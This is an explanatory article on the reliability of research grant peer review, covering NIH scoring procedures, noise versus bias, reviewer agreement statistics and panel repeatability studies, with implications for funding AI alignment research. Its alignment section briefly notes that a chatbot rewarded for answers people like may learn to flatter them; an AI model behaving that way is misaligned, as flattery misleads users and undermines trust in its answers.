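# Reviewer Agreement, Conservatism and Novelty Penalties in Grant Review, and What They Imply for Alignment Funding

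## How grant review works

Grant review is how research funders choose among proposals. Applicants describe work that nobody has done yet, other researchers judge the proposals, and the funder bases its decision partly on those judgements. Each judgement is therefore a forecast. People who study science funding have tried to find out how good these forecasts are by examining whether reviewers agree about the same proposal, whether projects with better scores turn out better, and whether reviewers mark down ideas that are new, risky or far from their own field.

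Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency of more than two dozen institutes and centres, most of them devoted to a disease or an organ. It has a budget of $47.5 billion and pays out more than 80% of its funds as grants, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). Its review procedure has several stages, which matter because a finding about "NIH reviewers" may concern three people writing alone or twenty people who have just argued in a meeting.

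### One proposal at the NIH

NIH sends applications for an R01, its standard grant for a single research project, to a review panel called a study section. A staff member called a scientific review officer runs the panel, and most of the members are scientists from outside the federal government, as the National Institute of Mental Health's *Peer Review Process* explains. Most R01 applications go to standing study sections, whose members serve in rotation and join before anyone knows which applications will arrive. For other applications, NIH recruits a special panel after receiving them.

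At least three members of the panel read the neuroscientist's application closely. Each writes a critique and enters preliminary scores on a scale from 1 (best) to 9. For most research project grant applications due since 25 January 2025, they follow NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which groups five older criteria into three factors. Reviewers give one score for the importance of the research (significance and innovation) and another for its rigour and feasibility, both on the same scale. They no longer score the third factor, the investigators and their institution. They only say whether the expertise and resources are sufficient for this project, and explain any gap. NIH made that change to limit the influence of general scientific reputation on the result.

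Each reviewer also gives an overall impact score, again from 1 to 9, for how likely the project is to have a strong and lasting influence on its field. No formula connects this score to the others, and reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide for applicants from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Two reviewers can therefore agree about every strength and weakness of an application and still give it different overall scores. The guidance also leaves reviewers room for judgment about new and risky work. Innovation counts to the extent that it makes a project more important, and a project with nothing novel in it may still be critically important. When feasibility is uncertain, NIH asks reviewers whether the potential for a major advance makes up for the uncertainty. The guidance therefore does not automatically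 penalize bold proposals, but whether reviewers do so in practice is an empirical question.

The panel normally discusses only the applications with the best preliminary scores, about the top half. If the neuroscientist's application is among them, the assigned reviewers present their views, the panel discusses them, and the assigned reviewers may change their scores. Then every member votes, including those who wrote no critique. Each gives a whole-number score in private, but by then the other members can see the assigned reviewers' scores. NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten. If six members of a panel of twenty vote 2, ten vote 3 and four vote 4, the mean is 2.9 and the application's final score is 29. An R01 application also gets a percentile, which ranks it against other applications to the same study section, with low numbers best.

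US law requires peer review of competing applications. NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process* describes two levels of review. The study section first judges scientific merit, then an advisory council at the institute judges relevance to the institute's mission. Both groups only advise. Programme officers, who are the institute's scientific staff, read the scores and critiques and draft a funding plan, and the institute's director makes the final choice.

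### The end of the funding line

Until recently, about half of the institutes simplified that last step with a cutoff in scores or percentiles, which NIH calls a payline. They funded nearly every application at or below the cutoff (low numbers are best) and few above it. NIH (2025) ended the practice starting with the January 2026 council round. Its policy, issued in November 2025, forbids institutes to rely on a cutoff in overall scores. They must read the whole peer review and also weigh their own priorities, the applicant's career stage, the geographic spread of grants and the money available.

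The agency's leaders defended the change in an August webinar (NIH, 2026). Jon Lorsch, the deputy director for extramural research, compared two applications with final scores of 30. Three reviewers each gave the first a 3, while the second received a 1, a 3 and a 6 before the panel settled on its final score. A strict funding line treats the two alike, even though the second has an enthusiastic supporter and a serious critic. Matthew Memoli, the principal deputy director, added that an otherwise strong application may fail because its very new approach gets a weak score for methods.

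A fair reply is that a cutoff at least let outsiders see how reviewers' scores affected funding. Institute directors writing for NIH (2026) in February conceded that applicants may now find it harder to judge their chances. DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, makes the complaint from a reviewer's perspective. The pseudonymous blogger looked up which applications from one study section round had won funding, found few, and recalled many more with scores that would once have been safe. The blogger puts the overall success rate at about 13% in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20%, and attributes much of the fall to a policy of multi-year funding. The blogger also admits to believing that almost all reviewers shade their supposedly objective scores towards the decision they want. A 2 can therefore mean "this is excellent" or "please fund this",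 which matters for anyone who treats scores as measurements.

Two further changes reduce the information that reaches the institutes. A lapse in federal funding in October 2025 left NIH with a backlog of missed meetings, and applications have since reached record numbers. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels preparing for the January 2027 councils discuss only 30–35% of applications. The middle third are labelled "competitive but not discussed" and remain eligible for funding, but the institute has three written critiques and no panel score for them. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes that panels keep scoring, but that NIH tell applicants and its own programme staff only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or "not discussed".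 One reason NIH gives is that scores have "imperfect discriminative ability", an acknowledgement that the difference between a 27 and a 31 may mean little. Comments closed on 13 October 2026, and in early November the Open Research Funders Group (ORFG) still described the plan as a proposal.

It is also less clear than it was who makes the final decisions. Lorsch said that institute directors still do, but Jennifer Troyer, who ran grant operations at the agency's genome institute until the end of 2025, told WXXI News that awards she had signed were stopped because the health department, the White House or its budget office had flagged them as unacceptable. Roll Call's *Lawmakers bristle at Trump effort for tighter control of NIH* (2026) reported in September on a further White House bid for control. Most published research on NIH review predates these events and describes an agency in which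 panel scores nearly determined which applications were funded, at least at the institutes that used a funding line.

### One officer, or a small committee

Other funders don't use large panels. In one common design, a programme officer decides largely alone. The officer may send the proposal to a few outside experts, call people who know the applicant, and ask the applicant questions, but isn't bound by anyone's score and can fund a project that most of the advisers disliked. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, is the usual example, and NIH has moved partway toward this design by giving up funding lines. In another design, a small standing committee of perhaps four to eight people decides. One member investigates each application and reports to the rest, then the committee votes or averages its scores. This is quick and cheap, and because the same few people see every application,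 they can compare proposals across the whole field. They also carry their opinions from one round to the next. Both designs are common among private foundations, including some that fund AI alignment research. In both, one person's view counts for far more than it would among twenty votes, and whether that is a defect depends on what kind of mistake that person is likely to make.

### Noise and bias

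If ten parents time a school race by stopwatch, some will press the button a little early and some a little late, so their times for the same child will differ. This scatter is noise, which has no consistent direction. If lane four is two metres too long, the child running in it will have a slow time on all ten watches. This is bias, an error in a consistent direction, and here it affects only one runner.

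Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces random error, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low largely cancel. It doesn't correct a bias that all the reviewers share for or against a proposal, and adding more reviewers would only estimate the wrong score more precisely. Comparing the reviewers' scores with each other wouldn't reveal the bias either, since it shifts them all in the same direction. Finding it requires checking the scores against evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgment.

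The same reasoning applies to scores. Write the score that reviewer $i$ gives to proposal $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = q_j + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $q_j$ is the score the proposal deserves, $b_j$ is the amount by which reviewers in general misjudge proposals of that kind, and $e_{ij}$ is the reviewer's individual scatter, which is zero on average. With $n$ independent reviewers, the mean score is $q_j + b_j$ plus a leftover error whose typical size is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of one reviewer's scatter. Take an invented case with $\sigma$ at 1.5 points on the nine-point scale, and suppose reviewers add half a point (a worse score) to any idea that strikes them as odd. Three reviewers bring the scatter down to about 0.87 points and twelve bring it down to about 0.43. The half-point penalty is the same with three reviewers, with twelve or with a thousand.

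Reviewer bias affects who gets funded only when it favors or penalizes some kinds of proposals. If reviewers scored every proposal half a point too harshly, the ranking would not change. The formula also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. That is doubtful for an NIH panel, whose members vote after hearing the same discussion and seeing the assigned reviewers' scores, so twenty of their votes provide less information than twenty independent reviews.

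Noise and bias can each lead to a rejection, but they call for different responses. An applicant rejected because of noise can reapply, there or elsewhere, with a decent chance of better luck, while one rejected because of bias will face it again wherever reviewers share it. A funder can reduce noise by adding reviewers, but to reduce bias it has to change who the reviewers are or what they look at, as NIH did when it stopped asking them to score an investigator's standing. Bias is also harder to detect. Anyone with two scores for the same proposal can see that reviewers disagree, but nobody knows $q_j$ on the day of the meeting.

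### Alignment research and its agendas

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train an AI system by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until its behaviour scores well on some measure. Because they don't write out its aims directly, the system may learn something other than what they had in mind. For example, a chatbot that people reward for answers they like may learn to flatter them.

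Alignment researchers disagree about what the core problem is, and they have grouped into agendas, research programmes that each share a view of the problem and how to solve it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study which computations inside trained networks produce which behaviour, hoping to check a system's reasoning directly. Researchers in scalable oversight worry that people will soon have to supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check unaided. One proposal is to have two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Agent foundations, long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mostly mathematics. Its proponents think the field lacks basic concepts for describing systems that pursue goals, and that experiments on today's models will not supply them.

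This usually makes alignment proposals harder to review than proposals on, say, kidney disease, where researchers may disagree about methods but broadly agree on what a healthy kidney does. A reviewer who believes that theorems about idealised agents will never apply to trained networks will rate an agent foundations proposal as unimportant, however good the mathematics is. A reviewer who works on agent foundations may likewise rate an interpretability proposal as unimportant. If the reviewer pool is evenly split between these views, the disagreement will look like noise, but if nearly all the reviewers share one view, their scores will look like consensus and one agenda will do badly every time.

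People in alignment, a young field, often say that a few reviewers who know one another judge most of its proposals. Research on other funders may suggest what to expect from such a pool. *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding* (Azoulay, 2023) describes the belief that peer review is cautious and penalizes bold ideas as one of the most widely shared beliefs about science, but notes that surprisingly little evidence supports it. Nora Volkow, who directs NIH's drug abuse institute, said in the August webinar that researchers had told her study sections behave this way, and she found it natural that reviewers prefer projects whose results they can predict. Azoulay also pointed out that most research on the subject measured novelty when it meant to measure risk. A reviewer can dislike an idea because it is unfamiliar, or like it and still fear that it will fail, and a small pool of reviewers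 might be prone to one of these and not the other.

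## How often reviewers agree about the same proposal

Anyone can calculate how well reviewers agree from two independent scores for each of several hundred proposals, and funders collect such scores in every round. Choosing a measure is harder, because two sensible ones are in common use and they can rank the same funders in opposite orders.

### Ranking proposals and matching scores

Suppose three reviewers score each of 100 proposals. The 300 scores vary partly because some proposals do better than others, and partly because the three reviewers of any one proposal differ among themselves. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from differences between proposals:

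$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance between proposals and $\sigma^2$ is the variance among reviewers of the same proposal (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). At an ICC of 1, reviewers of the same proposal always give identical scores. At 0, two scores for the same proposal are no more alike than two scores for different proposals. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, interpret values in between as correlations, so an ICC of 0.30 means that two reviews of the same proposal correlate at 0.30.

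A high ICC doesn't show that the reviewers are right, because if they share a bias against some proposals, the formula counts that bias as a real difference between proposals.

The average deviation index is the average distance, in points on the scale, between each reviewer's score and the proposal's mean score, so a lower index means closer scores. For example, scores of 4, 5 and 6 have a mean of 5 and distances of 1, 0 and 1, which gives an index of 0.67.

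If two teachers mark every essay between 68 and 72 out of 100, their marks never differ by more than four points, but they may disagree completely about which essay is best. The average deviation would be tiny, and the ICC could be zero.

This happens at real funders too. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, calculated both measures for four Norwegian funders that use a seven-point scale. The Foundation Dam had the closest scores of the four, with an average deviation of 0.54 points, and also the lowest ICC for a single review, 0.18. The Kavli Trust had the widest disagreement, 1.00 points, and a higher ICC of 0.26. Dam's proposals nearly all got similar scores, with a standard deviation of 0.84 points against 1.64 at Kavli, so half a point of disagreement was enough to shuffle their order. (Kavli had only twelve reviewers, so its figures may say more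 about those twelve people than about its procedure.)

The ICC is usually the more useful number for a funder that can't fund every proposal, because it concerns how proposals rank against each other.

### Averaging several reviews

Funders rarely act on one review. Averaging $k$ independent reviews leaves the differences between proposals alone and divides the variance among reviewers by $k$. The reliability of the average is then $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/k)$, which rearranges into the Spearman-Brown formula:

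$$\text{reliability of } k \text{ reviewers} = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \cdot \text{ICC}}$$

With Dam's ICC of 0.18, three reviewers give a reliability of $0.54/1.36$, or about 0.40. Thirteen give $2.34/3.16$, or 0.74, and fourteen give $2.52/3.34$, or 0.75. A funder with reviewers like Dam's needs fourteen per proposal to reach 0.75, a common benchmark for good reliability. Each added reviewer helps less than the one before. Going from one reviewer to three raises reliability by 0.22, while going from thirteen to fourteen raises it by just over 0.01.

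To see how reliability affects funding decisions, suppose that scores follow bell curves and the funder pays for a fifth of its proposals. The best fifth are the proposals that would score highest if an unlimited number of such reviewers rated them. Drawing lots would pick 20% of that best fifth. At a reliability of 0.2, the funder picks about 41% of it, at 0.5 about 57%, and at the conventional benchmark of 0.75 about 71%. Even at that benchmark, more than a quarter of the best proposals go unfunded. These figures treat the reviewers' collective opinion as correct, which it may not be.

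All of this holds only for independent reviews. Panel members who have heard the same discussion add less than the formula predicts.

### Sending NIH applications out again

In 2018, Elizabeth Pier, Molly Carnes and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published an experiment that later writers have cited as evidence that peer review is arbitrary. They reproduced NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real R01 oncology applications. NIH had eventually funded all 25, some only after revision. The reviewers followed NIH's instructions, wrote critiques and produced 83 overall ratings.

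The estimated ICC was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Reviewers of the same application also differed in the strengths and weaknesses they reported and in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes the team's surprise at this last difference, because each reviewer was consistent from one application to the next. For example, one reviewer might consistently give a 2 to applications with four weaknesses, while another might consistently give them a 4.

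*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) had already presented a similar figure from the project. Before any panel discussion, Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.084. Carnes and Pier listed 0.8 as the usual standard for reliable scores.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used a larger set of reviews, taken from a separate experiment on racial and gender bias. That experiment asked 412 scientists to act as primary reviewers for three R01 proposals each, out of a set of 48. The experimenters invented the applicants' names and dropped reviewers who noticed. Each proposal had about 26 reviewers, so Forscher and colleagues could separate the effect of the proposal from the effect of the reviewer much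 better than is possible with three reviewers per proposal.

NIH had funded half of the 48 proposals when they were first submitted. The rest were the original versions of proposals that NIH rejected at first and funded only after revision. Even so, the new reviewers' scores showed little consistent difference between proposals. For overall impact, the score that matters most for funding, the combined scores of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers. Both figures correspond to an ICC of about 0.08 for a single review.

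Reviewers agreed least about whether the research was important. For significance, a reliability of 0.5 required 17 reviewers if the aim was to rank proposals and 21 if it was to pin down their scores. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, with a reliability of 0.29 to 0.35 for three reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers were counting papers and past grants, which would lead different people to similar scores. Those counts can still be a poor guide to the project. NIH has since stopped asking for a score on the investigator, which may have been the right decision despite the higher agreement.

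Reviewers agreed even less in how they worded their critiques. Forscher and colleagues counted words in nine categories, such as praise, negation and terms for ability, and calculated that reaching a reliability of even 0.5 would take at least 86 reviewers. They admit that counting words is a crude way to compare critiques. One reviewer may write "never convincing" and another "fails" and mean the same thing.

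### What happens when weak proposals are left out

Both experiments share a weakness. All their proposals came from applicants whom NIH funded in the end, so the really poor applications were missing.

If the two teachers marked a whole school's essays, they would probably agree fairly well about which pupils write well. They would agree less if they marked only the ten best essays, even though neither had become a worse marker. In the formula, $\tau^2$ shrinks because the essays are now alike, $\sigma^2$ stays roughly the same, and the ICC drops. Statisticians call this range restriction.

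*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed how large the effect can be. It analysed reviewers' preliminary scores for 2,076 R01 applications submitted to NIH between 2014 and 2016, including those NIH never discussed, and for 72 proposals from a biomedical programme that the American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed, with three reviewers each. Over the full range, the ICC for a single review was 0.34 at NIH and 0.37 in the smaller set. For the average of three reviews, it was 0.61 and 0.64.

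They then ranked the proposals by average score and recalculated the ICC for only the top or bottom of the ranking. The estimate was zero or nearly zero for any group smaller than roughly the top 70% or roughly the bottom 40 to 45%. Erosheva and colleagues caution that with only two or three reviews per proposal, the usual statistical method returns exactly zero whenever the proposals' averages differ no more than reviewer scatter alone would produce. This can happen by chance even when real differences exist.

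Pier's 25 applications came from roughly the top 18% of submissions. NIH reviewers could agree reasonably well across all submissions and still show the zero agreement she found in this group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that NIH review as a whole is a lottery.

However, the demonstration overstates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues ranked proposals by the same scores they then used to calculate agreement. A proposal with three generous reviewers rises into the top group and an equally good one with three harsh reviewers drops out, so average scores within the group vary less than the proposals' quality does. This lowers the estimated ICC more than excluding the weak proposals would by itself. Pier's team instead calculated agreement from new reviewers' scores of applications that NIH's reviewers had already picked.

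We can roughly estimate the effect of range restriction by assuming bell-shaped scores with a full-range ICC of 0.34 and keeping only the top 18% of applications. If NIH had chosen these without error, a new set of reviewers should have an ICC of about 0.10. If NIH's selection was only as reliable as an average of three reviews, the ICC should be about 0.21. Pier's interval of 0 to 0.14 includes the first estimate but not the second. Range restriction could therefore explain most of her result and perhaps all of it, but the reviewers may also have agreed a little less than NIH's reviewers usually do.

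Forscher's result is harder to explain away. The proposals that were funded immediately had original panel scores averaging 1.9, while the failed versions averaged 3.9, with some as poor as 5.7. Two points is a large gap on a nine-point scale, and an ICC of 0.08 is well below 0.34. The sample still included few of the weakest proposals, since only four of the 48 had not been discussed at NIH. The reviewers also knew they were in a study and that no grant was at stake, so they may have read less closely than usual.

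Another reason not to dismiss the low figures is that a funder that can pay for one application in ten has to choose among strong applications, so agreement about which ones are hopeless is of little use. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee accept in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant peer review* that agreement about strong applications is important. But they argue that the existing scores can't show how much of it there is, because the agencies had asked reviewers to grade each proposal against everything that might come in. Reviewers might separate excellent from very good proposals more reliably if a funder gave them only those and asked for a comparison. That seems plausible, but it needs to be tested in an experiment.

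Evidence on fund-or-reject verdicts is consistent with this. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports how often pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application met a hypothetical cutoff, a score better than 2.0 on a scale where 1 is best. They agreed 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Agreement was higher for the poorer applications even though the gaps between reviewers' scores were wider, because scores of 3 and 4 both mean rejection, while 1.8 and 2.1 fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

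Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, found a similar spread when they controlled the flaws themselves. They gave 605 experienced reviewers short summaries of invented NIH proposals. When the summary described no weaknesses, 55% of reviewers gave it an overall score of 2. When it described problems with both the methods and the investigator, the most common score was a 5, chosen by only 29%. Schmaling and Gallo also report ICCs of 0.61 for the flawless summary and 0.26 to 0.28 for the flawed ones. These aren't comparable to Erosheva's numbers because they measure how consistently reviewers separated the six scores within one summary, such as significance and approach, not how consistently they told proposals apart.

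### Norway, Austria and the Marie Curie programme

The best evidence on ordinary grant review comes from funders' archives, where real money was at stake and the weak proposals are still in the data. Hesselberg and colleagues assembled 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications, written by 6,014 reviewers between 2013 and 2024. Most came from the Research Council of Norway, and the rest came from the Norwegian Cancer Society, Dam and the Kavli Trust. The team published its hypotheses and methods before analyzing the data, which leaves less room for picking out interesting-looking results.

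For a single review, the ICC ranged from 0.18 at Dam to 0.29 at the Cancer Society. Averaging the three to five reviews of a typical application raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65.

Mutz and colleagues found similar agreement among the Austrian Science Fund's reviewers in an earlier decade. They analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals from 1999 to 2009, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ICC was 0.26 for one review and 0.50 for the average of the two or three reviews a proposal usually received. The ICC for one review ranged from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities.

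| Reviews | ICC of one review | Reliability of the average | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier's experiment: 25 applications NIH later funded | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
| Forscher and colleagues: 48 NIH proposals, half funded at first | about 0.08 | 0.20 (three reviews) | about 36 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues: four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (three to five) | 8–14 |
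| Mutz and colleagues: Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | 0.50 (two to three) | 9 |
| Erosheva and colleagues: NIH, full range | 0.34 | 0.61 (three) | 6 |

The researchers judge these numbers on different scales, so their descriptions can make similar results sound opposite. Erosheva and colleagues call NIH's 0.61 good agreement because their scale counts anything from 0.60 to 0.74 as good. Hesselberg and colleagues say the Cancer Society's 0.65 falls short of good, which on their scale starts at 0.75.

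Comparisons between fields can also mislead. The humanities had the highest ICC in Austria, but in Norway humanities reviewers' scores were the furthest apart in points. Both can be true because reviewers can differ by several points and still agree on the order of proposals when the proposals themselves vary widely. In Austria, the between-proposal variance in scores was more than twice as large in the humanities as in the natural sciences. The Norwegian result also depends almost entirely on how one funder runs its humanities panels.

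The European Union's Marie Curie Actions, a large programme of research training and fellowships, seem to be an exception to the idea that experts' scores always scatter widely. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among the independent scores of the experts on each proposal, almost always three. These scores also agreed closely with the one the experts settled on after discussion. Both results held across grant types and years.

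But this agreement is weak evidence that the experts could rank proposals. According to Hesselberg and colleagues, the Marie Curie analysis used the average deviation index, which measures how close scores are in points. Pina and colleagues attribute part of the agreement to the high quality of the proposals. If nearly all the proposals are strong and get high scores, the scores will be close for the same reason that Dam's were, and the ICC may still be low.

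### Which reviewers disagree more

Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists agreed less than general panel members, although they had expected the opposite. Reviews by experts whom the funder had chosen for their subject knowledge differed by about 15% more than the average deviation of 0.57 points. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* likewise reports slightly larger gaps between pairs of reviewers with more expertise. Specialists may notice problems that generalists miss but disagree about how serious they are. Funders may also send specialists the most complicated applications. Hesselberg and colleagues can't rule this out, because the reviewers in their Norwegian data weren't assigned at random.

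The effect is also small in absolute terms. It was the largest association in the study, but 15% of the average deviation is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Reviewers responsible for an in-depth review disagreed roughly 6% less than ordinary panel members. Disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years, but the cause can't be determined from the data.

Similarity between reviewers had little effect on how much they disagreed, at least in the forms the team could measure. Disagreement was about 2% lower when reviewers were all of the same gender than when they were evenly split between men and women. A typical increase in the spread of reviewers' ages raised it by about 1%. These results don't show that a funder can fill a panel with similar people without affecting the scores much, because they measure only disagreement.

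That doesn't follow, because gender and age are demographic similarities, and the analysis didn't measure where reviewers trained, which methods they trust or which problems they think are important. Reviewers may share assumptions or belong to rival schools of thought whatever their age or gender. This gap matters for alignment, where the worry is about reviewers who hold the same view of the problem.

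Ratings of social science proposals in Austria were more scattered than in other fields, and Mutz and colleagues suggested, as one remedy, choosing reviewers who share the applicant's research paradigm. That would probably raise the ICC, but partly by excluding the people most likely to see what is wrong with the paradigm.

### Training and feedback

Training reviewers to use the scale in the same way would probably reduce disagreement only slightly. Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every score for the reviewer's general harshness, which is roughly what perfect training would do, and disagreement fell by about 1.5%. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications.

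This conflicts with Pier's experiment, where reviewers applied their own private scoring rules, and with Forscher's finding that some reviewers consistently scored higher than others. The settings differed, and the Norwegian reviewers may have had more practice with a common scale. Still, funders of this kind would gain little more from correcting for reviewers' habitual harshness.

A Cochrane systematic review cited by Hesselberg and colleagues found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training across grants and journals, and no clear evidence that any method works. At one Norwegian funder, the ICC of a single review was 0.29 even after an intervention meant to raise agreement. The ten trials are too few and too varied to show that training is useless, but they don't give a funder reason to choose any particular programme.

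Schmaling and Gallo still recommend that reviewers score practice proposals and discuss their differences before starting on real ones, and Hesselberg and colleagues expect modest gains from clearer criteria and more time per review. These measures cost little and are worth trying. Only adding independent reviewers has predictable results, and reaching 0.75 at the Norwegian funders would take about two to three times as many as they now use.

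### Carelessness and differing expertise

Some disagreement is error, as when a reviewer skims the methods section or reads the proposal late at night after four better ones. The simplest way to detect this is to have the same person score a proposal twice. Schmaling and Gallo, who found no earlier reports of anyone doing this for grants, had 83 of their reviewers score the same summaries again two weeks after the first round. The ICC between a reviewer's first and second overall scores was 0.61 for the flawless proposal, zero for the one with doubtful methods, and 0.53 and 0.62 for the other two.

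The groups that read flawed summaries had only 26 to 30 people each, so the zero may be due to chance. The second questionnaire also gave verbal labels such as "excellent" without their numbers, to make the earlier answers harder to remember. Even so, reviewers clearly don't always agree with themselves. Part of the apparent difference of opinion between two scientists would also appear if one scientist answered twice, two weeks apart.

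Reviewers who have read a proposal carefully can also disagree because they know different things. Suppose a proposal describes a trial of a new kidney drug. The nephrologist recognises a promising target and gives it a 2. The statistician sees that the trial is too small to detect a plausible benefit and gives it a 6. Each is right within their own expertise, and replacing the statistician with a second nephrologist would probably improve agreement but certainly make the review worse. Hesselberg and colleagues' *Registered report protocol* (2025) describes this sort of disagreement as partly desirable, since no reviewer has a complete overview of a field.

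Neither the ICC nor the average deviation index can show whether disagreement comes from reviewers' expertise or from chance factors such as tiredness. The Norwegian results offer a hint, since disagreement was slightly lower with more in-depth reviewing and slightly higher with more specialised knowledge, but both effects are too small to show how much of the disagreement each source explains.

The distinction changes what a funder should do with the scores. Averaging helps when reviewers differ because of carelessness. But averaging the kidney trial's scores gives a 4, which neither expert chose and which hides the fact that the trial is too small. The funder would learn more by reading the review behind the 6 and asking the nephrologist to respond to it. The blog post *peer review agreement* draws that conclusion from an argument by Lee, and objects to turning assessments into numbers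 before reviewers have compared their reasons. Lee also warns that legitimate differences can still make the outcome arbitrary. If a funder picks three reviewers from a broad field, the decision on the kidney trial may depend on whether one of them happens to be a statistician.

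## Whether panels repeat their choices and whether those choices predict results

Disagreement between reviewers matters to applicants only if it changes who gets funded. Two reviewers can give a hopeless proposal scores of 5 and 8 without changing the outcome, but a tenth of a point can decide whether a proposal at the funding line is funded. Researchers have therefore also tested the repeatability of decisions, by asking how many would change if other people had sat on the panel. Validity, or how well scores track the later value of the research, needs separate evidence, because a panel could make the same wrong choices every time.

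### Redrawing a panel from its own scores

*Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) covers 2,705 proposals that Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council considered in 2009. Forty-five panels of seven to thirteen people scored them, and the council funded 620 (23%).

The team simulated other panels by resampling the scores of the real ones. For a panel of nine, a computer picks nine scores at random from the nine that members gave a proposal, putting each back before the next pick, so one member's score may count twice and another's not at all. The new averages produce a new ranking, and some proposals cross the funding line.

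Of the 620 funded proposals, 59% lost in some of these draws. The other 255, or 9% of all applications, always won, while 1,662 applications, or 61%, never won. In the least consistent panel, one proposal's rank varied from fifth best to last.

A single losing draw was enough to take a proposal out of the "always funded" group, so a proposal that won 99 draws out of 100 would count towards the 59%. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a rerun would replace 59% of the grants.

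In another respect, the method understates the role of chance, because every simulated panel consists of people who sat in the same meeting and heard the same two spokespeople present the proposal. In one panel, all members agreed on the score for each of six proposals. Resampling identical scores always gives the same result, so all six counted as certain winners. The proposals may have been excellent, or one member may have persuaded the others, but the result would be the same either way. Graves and colleagues expected two real panels to differ more than their simulated ones, and proposed an experiment to test this.

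In a small survey, lead investigators spent a median of 22 working days on a proposal, or more than 65,000 days across the round. Panels of eleven made more decisions that held up under resampling than smaller panels did. Each additional reliable decision cost about A$18,500, or 3% of an average grant, which is a small expense for a funder that makes large grants.

### Sending the same proposals to a second panel

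Graves and colleagues summarise an older experiment in which new reviewers assessed 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), half of which the agency had funded. The decision changed for 25% of the proposals. Tossing a coin for each proposal would have changed about 50%, so the reviewers were roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The Australian council later ran this test when real funding was at stake. It put 60 duplicate applications for early-career funding before two separate panels, whose members didn't know which applications were duplicates. Both panels chose to fund the same 23% of applicants and reject the same 60%, so they disagreed about the other 17%. On average, each panel funded about 31%, which means each rejected roughly a quarter of the applicants the other funded.

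That is better than the 2009 figures might suggest, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. One likely reason is that the panels were choosing people more than projects. Reviewers in Forscher's experiment also agreed most about the investigator, and early-career schemes rely heavily on track records.

In a Finnish study, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) tested what panel meetings add to written scores. They randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels that assessed the same 65 proposals in clinical medicine and epidemiology. Two members of each panel scored each proposal before the panel discussed it. According to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026), the two panels agreed no better after discussion than the averages of their members' earlier scores did. A funder could have made equally repeatable decisions by averaging the written scores without holding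 the meetings.

### What happens in the meeting

Pier's project on NIH review, which produced the ICC of zero for reviewers working alone, also filmed its panels. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes four mock study sections with a total of 42 experienced reviewers. Three met in person and one by video. They followed NIH's procedure and reviewed cancer applications from the project's set of 25.

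The team again measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Average agreement within panels rose from 0.090 before discussion to 0.665 in the final votes, while agreement between panels fell from 0.231 to –0.052.

The application the team calls "Molloy" shows how this can happen. In two panels, the assigned reviewers gave it the same preliminary average, 3.0. In one of those panels, all three reviewers announced a final score of 4, and the chairperson remarked that they had raised serious concerns for such a good score. One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two immediately did the same. That panel's final score was 50, and the other panel's was 30. A third panel never discussed the application because its preliminary scores were too weak.

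Pier and colleagues counted 15 such challenges to someone else's score across the four meetings, and panels with more challenges also changed more scores. Reviewers who explained their own scores had no comparable effect. But with only four panels, this correlation describes little more than what happened in the recorded meetings.

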